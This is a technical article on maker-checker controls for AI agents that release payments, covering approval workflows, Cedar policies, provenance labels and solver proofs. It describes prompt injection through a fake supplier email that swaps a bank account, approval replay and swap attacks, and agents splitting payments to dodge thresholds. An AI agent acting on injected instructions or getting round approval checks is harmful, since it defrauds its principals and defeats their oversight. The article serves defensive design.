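Many companies let a clerk prepare a large payment but require a second person to approve it before the money leaves. Accountants call this maker-checker. Suppose Alice's company requires it for payments above 25,000 dollars. Alice entered INV-7, for 48,000 dollars, Carol approved the invoice, and Bob's agent now calls release_payment. Carol confirmed that the company owes the money, but only Bob has checked the payment itself, including the bank account it goes to. The company wants Dana, the manager, to check the payment too.

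If the engine allows the call, the payment goes out unchecked. If it refuses, Bob's agent gets the same answer that Alice's agent would get for this invoice, even though Dana's approval should let Bob's payment through and should never let Alice pay an invoice she entered. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) makes the same distinction with three verdicts (permit, review and deny), of which the strictest one applies. An approval satisfies a demand for review, but it cannot authorise anything that another rule denies.

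### Obligations and advice

XACML, a policy language from the standards body OASIS, handles such cases with obligations. The engine could permit Bob's payment and attach an obligation to get a manager's approval. The gateway would then ask Dana and release the payment only after she agreed. XACML also has advice, which the gateway may ignore, such as a suggestion to notify the supplier. The standard doesn't define specific obligations, so the people who write the policy and those who run the gateway have to agree on what each one means.

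A gateway that conforms to XACML must deny access unless it understands and can carry out every obligation. In 2004, a member of an OASIS mailing list objected that this rule could keep a surgeon from seeing an old X-ray. For payments, refusal is the better default because a late payment usually does less harm than a wrong one.

If the gateway ignores the obligation, it pays 48,000 dollars without Dana's approval. A reply in *XACML 3.0 Obligations*, a 2012 OASIS mailing-list exchange, points out that the decision point (here, the engine) can't know that the enforcement point (the gateway) failed to comply.

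Ignoring an obligation can also cause damage much later. OASIS's *XACML v3.0 Separation of Duties Version 1.0* (2024) uses obligations to build the action history. When Alice enters an invoice, the engine returns an instruction for the enforcement point to store a record of her action and send it with every later request about that invoice. A gateway that ignored this instruction would still enter the invoice correctly, but days later the engine would let Alice pay it because the gateway had not kept the record.

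Authorization API 1.0, final since January 2026, is more lenient than XACML. According to Gazitt and colleagues, a gateway may reject a "true" if it can't interpret the attached context (reasons, obligations or advice), but it doesn't have to. It could therefore receive "true, once a manager has approved", pay immediately, and still conform to the specification. A "false" always blocks the call, whatever the context contains, so a company that combines products from several vendors should attach the approval condition to a "false".

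Cedar doesn't support obligations, so the gateway needs its own list of policies that require approval. Open Policy Agent can return a reason with the refusal, such as `{"allow": false, "reason": "approval_required"}`, but the company still has to write the gateway code that acts on it.

### Three designs for a pending payment

| Design | First answer for Bob's payment | If the gateway doesn't recognise the answer | Main drawback |
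|---|---|---|---|
| Third outcome | Pending | May pay, if its code blocks only "deny" | Engine and gateway must both support it |
| Refusal with a reason | Refused, approval required | Doesn't pay, and nobody asks Dana | The reason needs an agreed meaning |
| Second request with the approval as a fact | Refused | Doesn't pay | The agent doesn't learn what is missing |

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) built the first design in *AEGIS*. Their gateway returns allow, block or pending. While a call is pending, the whole agent stops, and the software checks for a reviewer's decision every two seconds for up to five minutes. That limit suits a developer at a screen, but Dana may be in a meeting all morning. *AAuth* (2026), a draft protocol, also has the agent poll a server until somebody decides. In Jing's system, a request that expires without a response counts as refused, and the log does not attribute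 it to any individual.

The other two designs work well together, and McGuinness (2026), in *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile*, combines them in a draft extension to the Authorization API. The engine first returns a refusal that the gateway can act on:

```json
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": {
    "reason": "approval_required",
    "evaluation_id": "eval-5520",
    "access_request": {
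      "template": "payment_approval",
      "expires_at": "2026-12-01T10:25:00Z"
    }
  }
}
```

If `access_request` is present, an approval could change the engine's decision. The gateway submits a request to an approval service and gets a task number, which remains valid if the agent restarts, so the approval can take hours or days. Once somebody approves, the gateway sends the engine a new request with the approval in its context. The engine then applies its current policies and may still refuse, for example because Bob has left accounts payable. The draft gives the example of an agent making a vendor payment above a threshold (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

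The second request also works without the special refusal. If Dana approves tomorrow's payments in the ERP system today, the engine finds her approval the first time Bob's agent calls, so it only needs to be able to return allow or deny.

### Who may approve

McGuinness requires the approval service to check that an approver is eligible, including under separation-of-duty rules, before it reports a request as approved. The policy can repeat the check, so that a mistake in the service doesn't release the payment:

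```cedar
@on_refusal("ask_for_approval")
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"release_payment",
  resource
) unless {
  principal has acts_for &&
  resource has amount_usd &&
  (resource.amount_usd <= 25000 ||
    (context has approval &&
     context.approval.approver is Human &&
     context.approval.approver in Group::"payment-approvers" &&
     context.approval.approver != principal.acts_for &&
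     context.approval.call_hash == context.call_hash &&
     context.now < context.approval.expires_at))
};
```

The approver must be a human in the right group and must not be Bob, the person the agent acts for. Without the `is Human` test, a policy that only checked that the approver was not `Human::"bob"` could accept Bob's second agent, `Agent::"ap-agent-5"`. The test also excludes Dana's agents, so she has to decide for herself. The company can add a similar comparison for Alice, who entered the invoice. The gateway supplies `approval` only when the record is complete, so a single `has` test covers all its fields.

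The approver's name must come from a login that no agent can use. If Bob's agent could open the approval page with a password that Dana had saved on a shared machine, the record would list Dana as the approver and every test would pass. Requiring a hardware key or a fingerprint for each approval prevents this.

Cedar ignores the `@on_refusal` annotation when it evaluates the policy, but the gateway can read it. When Cedar refuses a call, the gateway should ask for an approval only if every policy that caused the refusal has this annotation. If Alice's agent tried to pay INV-7, the invoice rule would also forbid the call, so the gateway would refuse it without asking for approval. But if an agent has no permission to make payments at all, Cedar lists only the approval policy as the cause, and the gateway would ask Dana to review a payment that Cedar would refuse even with her approval. To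 prevent this, the gateway can first run a trial evaluation with a placeholder approval and contact Dana only if the result is allow.

### INV-7 from first request to payment

1. Bob's agent, ap-agent-4, calls release_payment with one argument, INV-7. The gateway looks up the amount, the supplier (V-3) and its bank account. It computes a hash of these details, a short fingerprint that changes if any of them changes.
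2. The engine refuses, and only the approval policy caused the refusal. The gateway opens an approval task and tells the agent that the payment is waiting. The agent can get on with other invoices.
3. The approval service rules out Bob and sends the request to Dana.
4. Dana signs in, reads the payment details and approves. The service stores an approval record.
5. The gateway locks INV-7 and V-3, looks up both again and recomputes the hash. It sends the engine a new request with Dana's approval, and the engine allows the payment.
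6. Before releasing the locks, the gateway marks the approval as used and reserves Bob's duty on the invoice, both in one transaction.
7. The gateway sends the payment to the ERP system under an operation key and confirms the reservation when the payment succeeds.

If Alice corrects the amount to 48,500 dollars between steps 4 and 5, the new hash doesn't match the one Dana approved, so the engine refuses the call and the gateway has to ask Dana again. If the ERP system's reply is lost after step 7, the approval still counts as used. The gateway may repeat the same operation with the same key, but a new payment needs a new approval.

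### What the approval record must contain

| Field | Value for INV-7 | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact payment | 48,000 dollars to the account ending 4410 | Somebody raises the amount after Dana has read it |
| Object versions | INV-7 version 12, V-3 version 4 | Somebody changes the supplier's bank account |
| Requester | Bob, through ap-agent-4 | Another clerk's agent uses the approval |
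| Approver | Dana | The engine can't check her eligibility |
| Expiry | Tuesday, 16:00 | A forgotten approval still works months later |
| Use | Unused | The agent pays twice on one approval |

Jing's first version compared only a hash of the *stated* action, so an attacker could get a harmless file approved, replace its contents and have the system run the new version. In an end-to-end test with seven variants of this attack, two deleted a decoy file. None ran after Jing fixed the fault.

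Rechecking the exact bytes just before execution raised the block rate for altered actions from 61.3% to 90.3%. Making each approval usable only once raised the block rate for replayed approvals from 77.8% to 100%. The benchmark has only 31 cases of altered actions and misused approvals, so the percentages are rough. The part of the system that runs the action also records the approval as used, because a failure in a separate reporting step could otherwise leave the approval valid. The replay fault had looked like a passing case in the ordinary results, and Jing found it only by using an old approval again.

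For payments, the hash has to cover the details that the gateway looked up as well as the bytes of the call. The only argument of release_payment is the invoice number, which stays the same when somebody changes the amount or the supplier's bank account. The ERP system should compare the hashed details with the payment it is about to make.

A company also has to choose between hashing selected fields and hashing the version numbers of whole records. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) takes the stricter approach for build scripts. It hashes the bytes the human read, so any edit invalidates the approval. Hashing an invoice's version number has the same effect, so even a new comment on INV-7 would send the payment back to Dana. Hashing selected fields avoids this, but whoever chooses the fields might leave out one that matters. For payments, a few repeated approvals are probably a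 smaller problem than a missed field.

McGuinness's draft requires approvals to expire and ties them by default to the original subject, action, resource and relevant context. A context field counts as relevant only if the engine declares it. If the amount is only in the context and the engine hasn't declared it, Dana's approval covers any amount. Making the amount a property of the resource or the action avoids this.

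The draft doesn't limit an approval to one use either. McGuinness expects that an approval will typically cover a class of later requests, so agents that need many small permissions would need far fewer approvals. That is reasonable for access to documents, but it defeats the purpose of maker-checker, because Dana would be approving payments she had never seen.

### What the approver sees, and how often

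Dana's approval adds little if she clicks "approve" without reading the request. There is little direct evidence on how carefully people review agents' requests. Yuan and colleagues tested attacks, delays and false alarms, but did not test their reviewers. Jing remarks that "humans are persuadable" but does not measure how carefully they review.

Two of the models in Jing's prompt experiment needlessly asked for confirmation in at least 28% of calls on harmless tasks. Yuan and colleagues' fixed rules raised 6 false alarms in 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. The tests used different tasks, so they don't show how much better fixed rules are. But for an agent that makes 2,000 harmless calls a day, 1.2% means 24 requests and 28% means 560, which is more than anyone could read with care.

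Eisenach and colleagues reserve human review for actions that the system can't undo and whose reach nobody has limited beforehand. A second model reviews each of these actions first, and a human decides only if the reviewer and the agent still disagree. If no human is available, the system refuses the action by default. Limiting review to these actions suits maker-checker well, since a draft payment that Bob can delete doesn't need Dana's approval. But the model review is unsuitable, because if the reviewer and the agent agreed that the payment to V-3 was safe, it would go out without a second person seeing it.

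Yuan and colleagues show the reviewer the tool's name, its full arguments and any warning signs. Eisenach and colleagues show the agent's reason and the reviewing model's verdict as well as the call, but they warn that a reason written by a model can omit where a value came from. For INV-7, Dana's screen could show the following, all taken from the ERP system:

- Pay 48,000 dollars to V-3, account ending 4410.
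- Alice changed this bank account yesterday.
- Alice entered the invoice, Carol approved it, and Bob is requesting payment.
- The supplier's original bill, as an attachment.

The second line is the most likely to make Dana pick up the phone, and an agent summarising the payment could easily leave it out. The agent's own explanation can appear below these facts, labelled as unverified.

In IETF's *Txn Challenge* (2026), a draft extension to OAuth (a common protocol for delegating access), the system that will carry out the operation issues the demand for approval. Once the operation is approved, an authorization server issues a token describing it. Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) contrasts this with current agents, where "human approval" often means a local confirmation question that the protected system can't verify. In the invoice example, the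 ERP system would describe the payment and later check the token, so the agent couldn't misdescribe the payment to Dana or invent her answer.

### Thresholds, split payments and batches

A threshold is the simplest way to reduce the number of requests. If 15 of the company's 200 weekly payments exceed 25,000 dollars, Dana has 15 to read and can give each one several minutes. The other 185 still have to pass the conflict rules.

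The danger is that somebody splits a payment to stay under the threshold. Bob could do this deliberately, but his agent might also do it just to finish the task. In the OpenID Foundation's announcement, Nick Davis of the identity company Okta describes agents that reach a policy boundary and work around it "in increasingly complex ways". Two payments of 24,000 dollars would settle INV-7 without Dana. The company can apply the threshold to a total instead, although each version leaves a gap:

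| Threshold applies to | Split that still gets through |
|---|---|
| Each payment | INV-7 paid in two halves |
| All payments on one invoice | The bill entered as two invoices of 24,000 dollars |
| All payments to one supplier in 30 days | One business registered as two suppliers |
| All payments to one bank account in 30 days | Money spread over several accounts or months |

The total should include payments by everyone in the department, or Alice and Bob could each pay half. It should also include reserved payments, because otherwise two halves sent at the same time could both pass. Reviewing a random sample of small payments helps cover the remaining gaps, since nobody can be sure that a given amount will escape review.

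Applying the threshold to totals brings back some of the approval requests it had removed. If a supplier sends ten bills of 4,000 dollars in a month, the seventh takes the total past 25,000 dollars, so Dana has to approve the last four. She could approve a monthly limit for that supplier's bank account in advance, but she would then be approving bills that hadn't arrived yet. That may be acceptable for a fixed rent, but less so for a consultant whose bills vary.

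Batching interrupts Dana less often, though the number of payments stays the same. She might review the week's 15 large payments together on Thursday afternoon, which also lets her notice two similar amounts going to the same account. But she might check only the total and approve everything with one click. Listing payments to new or recently changed bank accounts first, and requiring a separate decision on each one, makes that harder.

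McGuinness's draft allows a request to contain several items. Each item gets its own status and approval, and the gateway must re-evaluate each one separately, so approval of the whole batch never authorises a payment. Dana can reject one payment without delaying the other 14. If Alice corrects one of the invoices after the review, only that payment has to go back to Dana.

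## Using the origin of arguments in the decision

Suppose Alice enters INV-10, a bill for 9,000 dollars from supplier V-5, and Carol approves it. Bob asks his agent to pay it. The agent reads an email, apparently from the supplier, saying that V-5 has changed banks and now uses an account ending 9035, so it calls release_payment with that account number. The gateway allows the payment because three different people have entered, approved and paid the invoice, and the amount is too small to need Dana's approval. But whoever wrote the email chose where the money went, and probably owns the account.

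The earlier version of release_payment avoided this problem because it took only an invoice number, and the gateway and the ERP system looked up the account. That design is still safer, but some payment tools accept an account number, for instance to pay refunds, and an agent can also copy a false number from an email into the supplier's record. The action history shows who made each call but not where its arguments came from. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this kind of attack within-tool hijacking because the agent uses the expected tool with an argument that an attacker chose.

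### Labels for trust and confidentiality

A provenance label records where a value came from, or how sensitive or trustworthy it is. Trust labels limit what the value may influence, and confidentiality labels limit where it may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes a simple and a detailed version of each. The simple labels mark a value as trusted or untrusted, and as public or secret. The detailed ones list everyone who could have written the value and everyone who may read it.

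When software computes a value *z* from *x* and *y*, the labels combine like this:

- trust(*z*) = min(trust(*x*), trust(*y*))
- writers(*z*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)
- readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

For example, suppose V-5 emails Alice and Bob to offer a discount, and Bob's agent subtracts it from the invoice total:

| Value | Trust | Possible writers | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
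| Invoice total, from the ERP system | Trusted | Alice | Alice, Bob, Carol, V-5 |
| Discount, from the email | Untrusted | V-5 | Alice, Bob, V-5 |
| Amount after the discount | Untrusted | Alice, V-5 | Alice, Bob, V-5 |

The agent may send the new amount to V-5, which is a permitted reader, but a rule that payments need a trusted amount would stop the agent from paying it. For separation of duty, the list of writers is more useful than the simple trust label, because conflict rules compare people.

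### Requiring the account number to come from the vendor master file

The vendor master file is the ERP system's list of suppliers and their bank details. Suppose Erin, another colleague, maintains it. The company wants every payment to go to the account in this file, and wants somebody other than the person who entered the invoice to have set that account number. For each payment, the gateway looks up the supplier's entry and adds it to the request as `master`, but only if the entry is complete:

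```cedar
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"release_payment",
  resource
) unless {
  resource has entered_by &&
  context has account &&
  context has master &&
  context.account == context.master.number &&
  context.master.set_by != resource.entered_by
};
```

The file has an account ending 6120 for V-5, so Cedar refuses the payment to 9035. If Bob's agent tries again with 6120, this policy no longer forbids the payment, because Erin set that number and Alice entered the invoice. If Alice had done both, Cedar would refuse the payment. Comparing who set the number with who entered the invoice adds a conflict between maintaining a supplier and entering its invoices. The company's matrix doesn't contain that conflict, so the matrix's owners have to agree to it.

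The policy compares the two numbers without tracing where the agent got its number. If the email had contained the correct number, using it would have done no harm. But if Erin's agent copies 9035 from the email into the master file, the next payment to that account passes every test. To prevent this, the gateway also needs a rule for changes to the file. The gateway has no older, trusted copy of the new number to compare with, so the rule has to check what the agent read before making the change.

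### How FORGE tracks what influenced a call

FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built to enforce Datalog rules, keeps this information in an event graph. Each node is a message, a tool call or a tool result. An edge from one event to another means that the later event may depend on the earlier one. For Bob's payment, the graph could contain these events:

| Event | May depend directly on |
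|---|---|
| 1. Bob asks his agent to pay INV-10 | None |
| 2. The agent calls a tool to read V-5's emails | 1 |
| 3. The tool returns the email with account 9035 | 2 |
| 4. The agent looks up V-5 in the vendor master file | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5. The lookup returns account 6120 | 4 |
| 6. The agent calls release_payment with 9035 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

FORGE can't observe which parts of its input a model used, so it assumes that each output depends on everything in the conversation so far. An unnecessary edge may cause a needless refusal, but a missing edge can hide an influence that the policy should have considered. Labels follow the edges through a recursive rule:

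```prolog
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
```

If the email is untrusted, event 6 is tainted. It would still be tainted if the agent had used the correct account number, 6120, because its edges would be the same. A rule against tainted payments therefore blocks both payments, so a policy has to check the account number itself to allow the correct one.

FORGE handles each call as follows:

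1. It intercepts the call and finds the message that led to it.
2. It waits until the policy engine has received every event that the message may depend on.
3. It collects facts about the call, such as the tool and its arguments.
4. It adds the caller's identity and roles, which it takes from verified credentials.
5. It adds the relevant part of the event graph.
6. The engine evaluates the policy on these facts, usually in under a millisecond.
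7. FORGE blocks or releases the call according to the engine's answer.

When FORGE blocks a call, it returns an explanation to the agent, which can then correct the problem and try again.

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that FORGE enforces the policy if two conditions hold. The first is complete mediation, which means that no relevant call bypasses FORGE. The second is faithful observation, which means that the facts given to the policy correctly describe the events, dependencies and identities. If the agent fetched V-5's email through a network library that FORGE doesn't monitor, event 3 would be missing from the graph and the payment would look untainted. The graph can also be incomplete if a monitored function starts parallel tasks that send messages before FORGE has recorded them.

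### What FORGE blocked in tests

Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The information-flow policy refuses any consequential call once the agent has read something untrusted, and stops confidential data from reaching people without clearance. The provenance policy checks individual arguments. When untrusted content may have influenced a call that sends something out, the destination must come from the user's request, the operator's records or another trusted source, and the user must have asked for that kind of action.

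All four setups below used a simple prompting defence that showed the agent the user's request again after each batch of tool results. The figures are averages over five rounds, each with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| With a model-chosen list of tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
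| With the information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| With the provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The two FORGE policies stopped almost the same share of attacks, but the agent completed nearly twice as many ordinary tasks under the provenance policy. Its completion rate was still about 21 percentage points lower than with the repeated request alone. The provenance policy blocked at least one call in 151 of the 485 ordinary runs, and the agent finished the task in only 36 of those.

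The 0.9% rate overstates the damage, because AgentDojo counts one type of attack as successful when the agent attempts the harmful calls, even if FORGE blocks them all. Without those cases, the rate is 0.2%, or 10 of 4,745 attacks. In all ten, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, so there was no tool call for FORGE to check.

An argument's origin is sometimes not enough to decide whether to allow a call. If a user asks an agent to delete the largest file, every file's identifier comes from the same listing, so a label recording that origin can't show which file is the right one. The provenance policy works out which file is largest and compares the result with the agent's choice. A request to pay the oldest unpaid invoice would need a similar calculation.

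Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE's access control on MALADE, a group of agents that assess whether a type of drug is linked to a health outcome. One agent queries drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. The policy allowed this only if the agent had already obtained a supervisor's approval and was working for a user with the right role. An approval was valid only for the session in which the agent obtained it.

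Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries, and all 15 trials broke the policy. With FORGE, no unauthorised query went through. After each refusal, the agents obtained approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct in both versions, and the average time per trial rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds with FORGE. This is good evidence that FORGE can enforce the order of steps across several agents, but weaker evidence about separation of duty. The refusal message included an instruction to keep calling the registration tool until it gave approval, and a manager who approved payments that way would be no check on Bob.

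### Fides, CaMeL and ToolFence

Fides is the agent system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft. CaMeL comes from Google DeepMind, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works before adding checks of their own. These systems and ToolFence differ in what they label and who assigns the labels:

| System | What it labels | Who assigns the labels |
|---|---|---|
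| Fides | Messages, tool results and stored variables, by trust and permitted readers | Trusted code around each tool |
| CaMeL | Every value in the agent's program, by source and permitted readers | The interpreter that runs the program |
| ToolFence | Each argument, by the exact value or source it must have | A separate model that sees only the user's request and approved tool definitions |

Fides hides untrusted data from the model that plans the task. When a tool returns V-5's email, Fides stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass this variable to another tool, and the contents keep their label. A policy can therefore accept untrusted text in the body of a message but refuse an untrusted recipient.

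In CaMeL, a privileged model writes a short program from the user's request without seeing any emails. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts data such as the account number from the email when the program needs it. An instruction hidden in the email can change the extracted number but not the steps of the program. The number also remains untrusted, so CaMeL's policy can refuse to send money to that account. In a similar example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a recipient's address extracted from an untrusted email keeps the email's label.

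ToolFence gives each sensitive argument a required origin. The value must match one in the user's request or a trusted record, or come from a named field that a particular tool returned in the current session. For INV-10, the account would have to come from a lookup in the vendor master file, and ToolFence would refuse the payment if no lookup had taken place. In Li and colleagues' tests on Agent Security Bench, removing these argument checks raised the share of successful attacks from 5.1% to 24.0%.

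However, because ToolFence derives these requirements from the user's request, Bob could tell his agent to "pay the account in V-5's email", which would make the email an accepted source. ToolFence also accepts fixed rules from the company, so the company should put the requirement to use the master file in those rules. If a call isn't covered, a second model can approve an extension, but Li and colleagues found that it sometimes approved overly broad permissions, so the company should not let that model override a conflict rule.

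*Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses the agent's own model to label the source of each argument. This is easy to add to existing software, but an email that causes the model to use a false account might also cause it to label the master file as the source. Separate labelling software also makes mistakes. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* that their system identified the origin correctly 77.4% of the time on 20 real tools. For payments, a developer can avoid much of this guesswork by writing the labels into the few tools that return bank details.

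### Why labels spread

If Bob's agent reads one untrusted email, the text may influence everything its model writes for the rest of the session. A cautious system marks all of that output as untrusted, including the arguments of later calls. The results of those calls inherit the label, and so do the agent's summaries of them. Confidentiality labels spread in the same way. *PACE* (2026) attributes this problem of spreading labels to steps that software can't inspect, because precise tracking would require every step that transforms data to pass the labels on.

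Costa and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary AgentDojo tasks, again with GPT-4o. "One label" means that the whole conversation shares a label.

| Tasks | No policy | Policy with one label | Policy with Fides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted data in variables recovered some of the lost tasks, except in travel, where the policy already allowed most of the tools and the model struggled to use the variables. Many banking tasks still failed because they required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a company labelling its own data has no such list of future attacks.

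Labels on whole sessions can be even stricter. In *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026) combined the restrictions of every tool in a session, so adding a tool could only make the session more restricted. The default mode blocked 79.2% of policy pairs and 95.5% of triples, while a more permissive mode blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. These percentages cover all possible combinations, many of which agents may never need, but they suggest that such restrictions accumulate quickly.

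Labelling each argument separately helps. Fan and colleagues give each argument a role, so a web page may supply the text of an email but not its recipient. With perfect labels, this approach completed all the legitimate tasks and stopped all the attacks in their small diagnostic tests. On AgentDojo, where software had to infer the labels and roles, it stopped every attack on the three strongest models but completed only 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks. *NOMOS* (2026) found that checks on origin wrongly blocked tasks in which the agent had to find the legitimate target itself, as it would when paying a new supplier from the details on its bill.

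### What relabelling can and cannot fix

Every supplier's account number in the vendor master file originally comes from the supplier, so the company has to accept some outside data. It therefore needs an authorised way to change the label on that data. Zhou and Zhang distinguish endorsement, which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, from declassification, which permits the release of restricted data.

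For V-5's new account, Erin could phone the supplier on a number already in the file and confirm the change. The system would then endorse 9035 as V-5's account, but the rest of the email would stay untrusted. Fan and colleagues do this with a certificate that names the failed check and the procedure that resolved it, limits the kind of argument that may use the value, and keeps the record of the original source. The company should also tie the certificate to V-5, so that nobody can use it to pay another supplier's invoice into the same account. *ChainCaps* (2026) similarly blocks restricted data from reaching a destination unless the call has a valid declassification token.

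Fides can also relax a rule when the data can carry very little information. For example, a quarantined model might read an email and output only yes or no to indicate whether it contains a meeting request. That leaves little room for a hidden instruction, so a policy may let the answer influence the next step. This doesn't work for an account number, which can't be reduced to yes or no. Zhou and Zhang point out that even a single word can be too powerful, using the example of whether somebody has approved a confidential draft for release. A "yes" should count only if it comes from a person with the authority to approve. The same applies to whether V-5 has confirmed the new account.

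Relabelling should therefore be a duty in the conflict matrix, separate from entering invoices and releasing payments. Otherwise Alice could enter a false invoice and endorse her own bank account for it. The history should record who endorsed each account number, as it does for other duties.

Endorsement can't restore a label that the system has lost. If Bob's agent saves the account number in its notes without a label, and a later session treats the notes as trusted, nothing prompts anyone to check the number. Endorsement also doesn't help when the person giving the instruction or doing the check has been deceived. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord", and ToolFence accepted it. Erin would make the same mistake if she confirmed V-5's new account by calling the phone number in the email.

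## Proving that the policy set keeps duties apart

The Cedar policies for the invoice rule gave the right answers for INV-5 and INV-7. Those are only two requests, and a company's policy set may grow to dozens of policies that several people edit. A program can check every possible request and either prove that nobody can pay an invoice they entered or produce a request that breaks the rule.

### What an SMT solver does

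The program is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which searches for values that make a formula true. If *x* is a whole number with *x* > 5 and *x* < 7, the solver returns *x* = 6. If *x* > 5 and *x* < 6, it returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no whole number fits. The solver has built-in rules for reasoning about numbers, text and sets, so it doesn't try every number.

To prove a rule, an engineer gives the solver the rule's negation. Any values that satisfy the negation are a counterexample. If the negation is unsatisfiable, the rule always holds.

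### From Cedar policies to a formula

Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe how to translate a policy set into such a formula:

1. Join each policy's scope and conditions into one true-or-false expression.
2. Replace the agent and the invoice with unknowns, and each attribute with an unknown function. For example, `entered_by` becomes a function that takes an invoice and returns a human. The solver can choose any such function, so a proof covers whatever data the ERP system holds.
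3. Combine the expressions, so that Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does.
4. Require a sensible hierarchy, in which no team can be its own ancestor.

The last step depends on Cedar being a restricted language. A Cedar policy has no general loops, so it can refer to only a fixed number of entities. The translation states the requirement for those entities alone, because a statement about *every* team could leave the solver searching without an answer. The resulting formulas are decidable, which means a method exists for settling every one of them.

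A mistake in the translation could produce a false proof, so Cedar's developers use Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step of a mathematical argument. In 2024, Cutler and colleagues proved in Lean that a forbid policy always overrides permits, but their proof of the translation was on paper. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) completes that proof in Lean and adds proofs for five kinds of analysis. If the solver is correct, a "verified" result holds for every well-formed input, and every counterexample is real. Writing the 21,747 lines of proof exposed subtle bugs in the translation.

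These proofs don't cover every part of the system. Torlak assumes the solver is correct. The engine that companies run is written in Rust, and its developers test it against the Lean model on random inputs. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) argues that this approach moves trust elsewhere without eliminating it. The proofs also assume well-formed inputs, so they don't cover a request if the gateway leaves out an entity that a policy refers to.

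### Proving the invoice rule

Here is a small schema for the example:

```cedar
entity Human;
entity Team;
entity Agent in [Team] { acts_for: Human };
entity Invoice { entered_by: Human, amount_usd: Long };
action release_payment appliesTo {
  principal: [Agent], resource: [Invoice]
};
```

The policy set has the original permit policy for accounts payable and the forbid policy that compares `acts_for` with `entered_by`. For agent *a* and invoice *i*, Cedar therefore allows a payment exactly when

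payables(*a*) ∧ ¬(actsFor(*a*) = enteredBy(*i*))

The property to prove is that Cedar never allows a payment when the invoice's `entered_by` equals the agent's responsible human. Its negation is that some agent and invoice satisfy

payables(*a*) ∧ ¬(actsFor(*a*) = enteredBy(*i*)) ∧ actsFor(*a*) = enteredBy(*i*)

In the solver's own language, a simplified version looks like this:

```lisp
(declare-sort Human 0)
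(declare-sort Agent 0)
(declare-sort Invoice 0)
(declare-const a Agent)
(declare-const i Invoice)
(declare-fun payables (Agent) Bool)
(declare-fun acts_for (Agent) Human)
(declare-fun entered_by (Invoice) Human)

(assert (payables a))                            ; the permit applies
(assert (not (= (acts_for a) (entered_by i))))   ; the forbid does not
(assert (= (acts_for a) (entered_by i)))         ; the payer entered it
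(check-sat)
```

The solver answers `unsat`, because the last two assertions contradict each other whatever the names are.

Nobody has to write this formula by hand. The company can describe the forbidden payments as a second policy set, `own_invoice.cedar`:

```cedar
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"release_payment",
  resource
) when {
  principal.acts_for == resource.entered_by
};
```

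This file is only for the analysis and must never reach the live engine. Cedar's command-line tool then checks that no request is allowed by both sets:

```
cedar symcc --principal-type Agent \
  --action 'Action::"release_payment"' \
  --resource-type Invoice --schema company.cedarschema \
  disjoint --policies1 live.cedar --policies2 own_invoice.cedar
```

Each run covers one type of principal, one action and one type of resource. If employees can also send payment requests under their own names, the company needs another run for them. The tool warns that it ignores policy templates, which are policies with blanks for the application to fill in. The proof would not cover a permission granted through a template.

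### Two mistakes the solver can find

**A careless permit.** Suppose the company had written the rule as an exception to the permit policy, with no separate forbid:

```cedar
permit (
  principal in Team::"accounts-payable",
  action == Action::"release_payment",
  resource is Invoice
) unless {
  principal.acts_for == resource.entered_by
};
```

The proof still succeeds, because this policy allows the same requests. Then somebody adds a policy to speed up small payments:

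```cedar
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"release_payment",
  resource
) when {
  resource.amount_usd < 100
};
```

The solver can now satisfy the formula through the new policy. It might return this counterexample:

| Entity | Parent | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| `Agent::"A"` | None | `acts_for` = `Human::"H"` |
| `Invoice::"I"` | None | `entered_by` = `Human::"H"`, `amount_usd` = 0 |

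The names are arbitrary, since any values that fit will do. The counterexample also shows that the new policy lets agents outside accounts payable make payments. With the separate forbid policy in place, the invoice rule would still have held after this change, because no permit can override a forbid. That is a good reason to write conflict rules as forbid policies.

**An optional attribute.** Suppose the company imports old invoices with no record of who entered them. A developer changes the schema to `entered_by?: Human`, where the question mark makes the attribute optional. Cedar's validator now rejects the forbid policy for reading an attribute that may be missing, so the developer changes its condition:

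```cedar
when {
  resource has entered_by &&
  principal.acts_for == resource.entered_by
}
```

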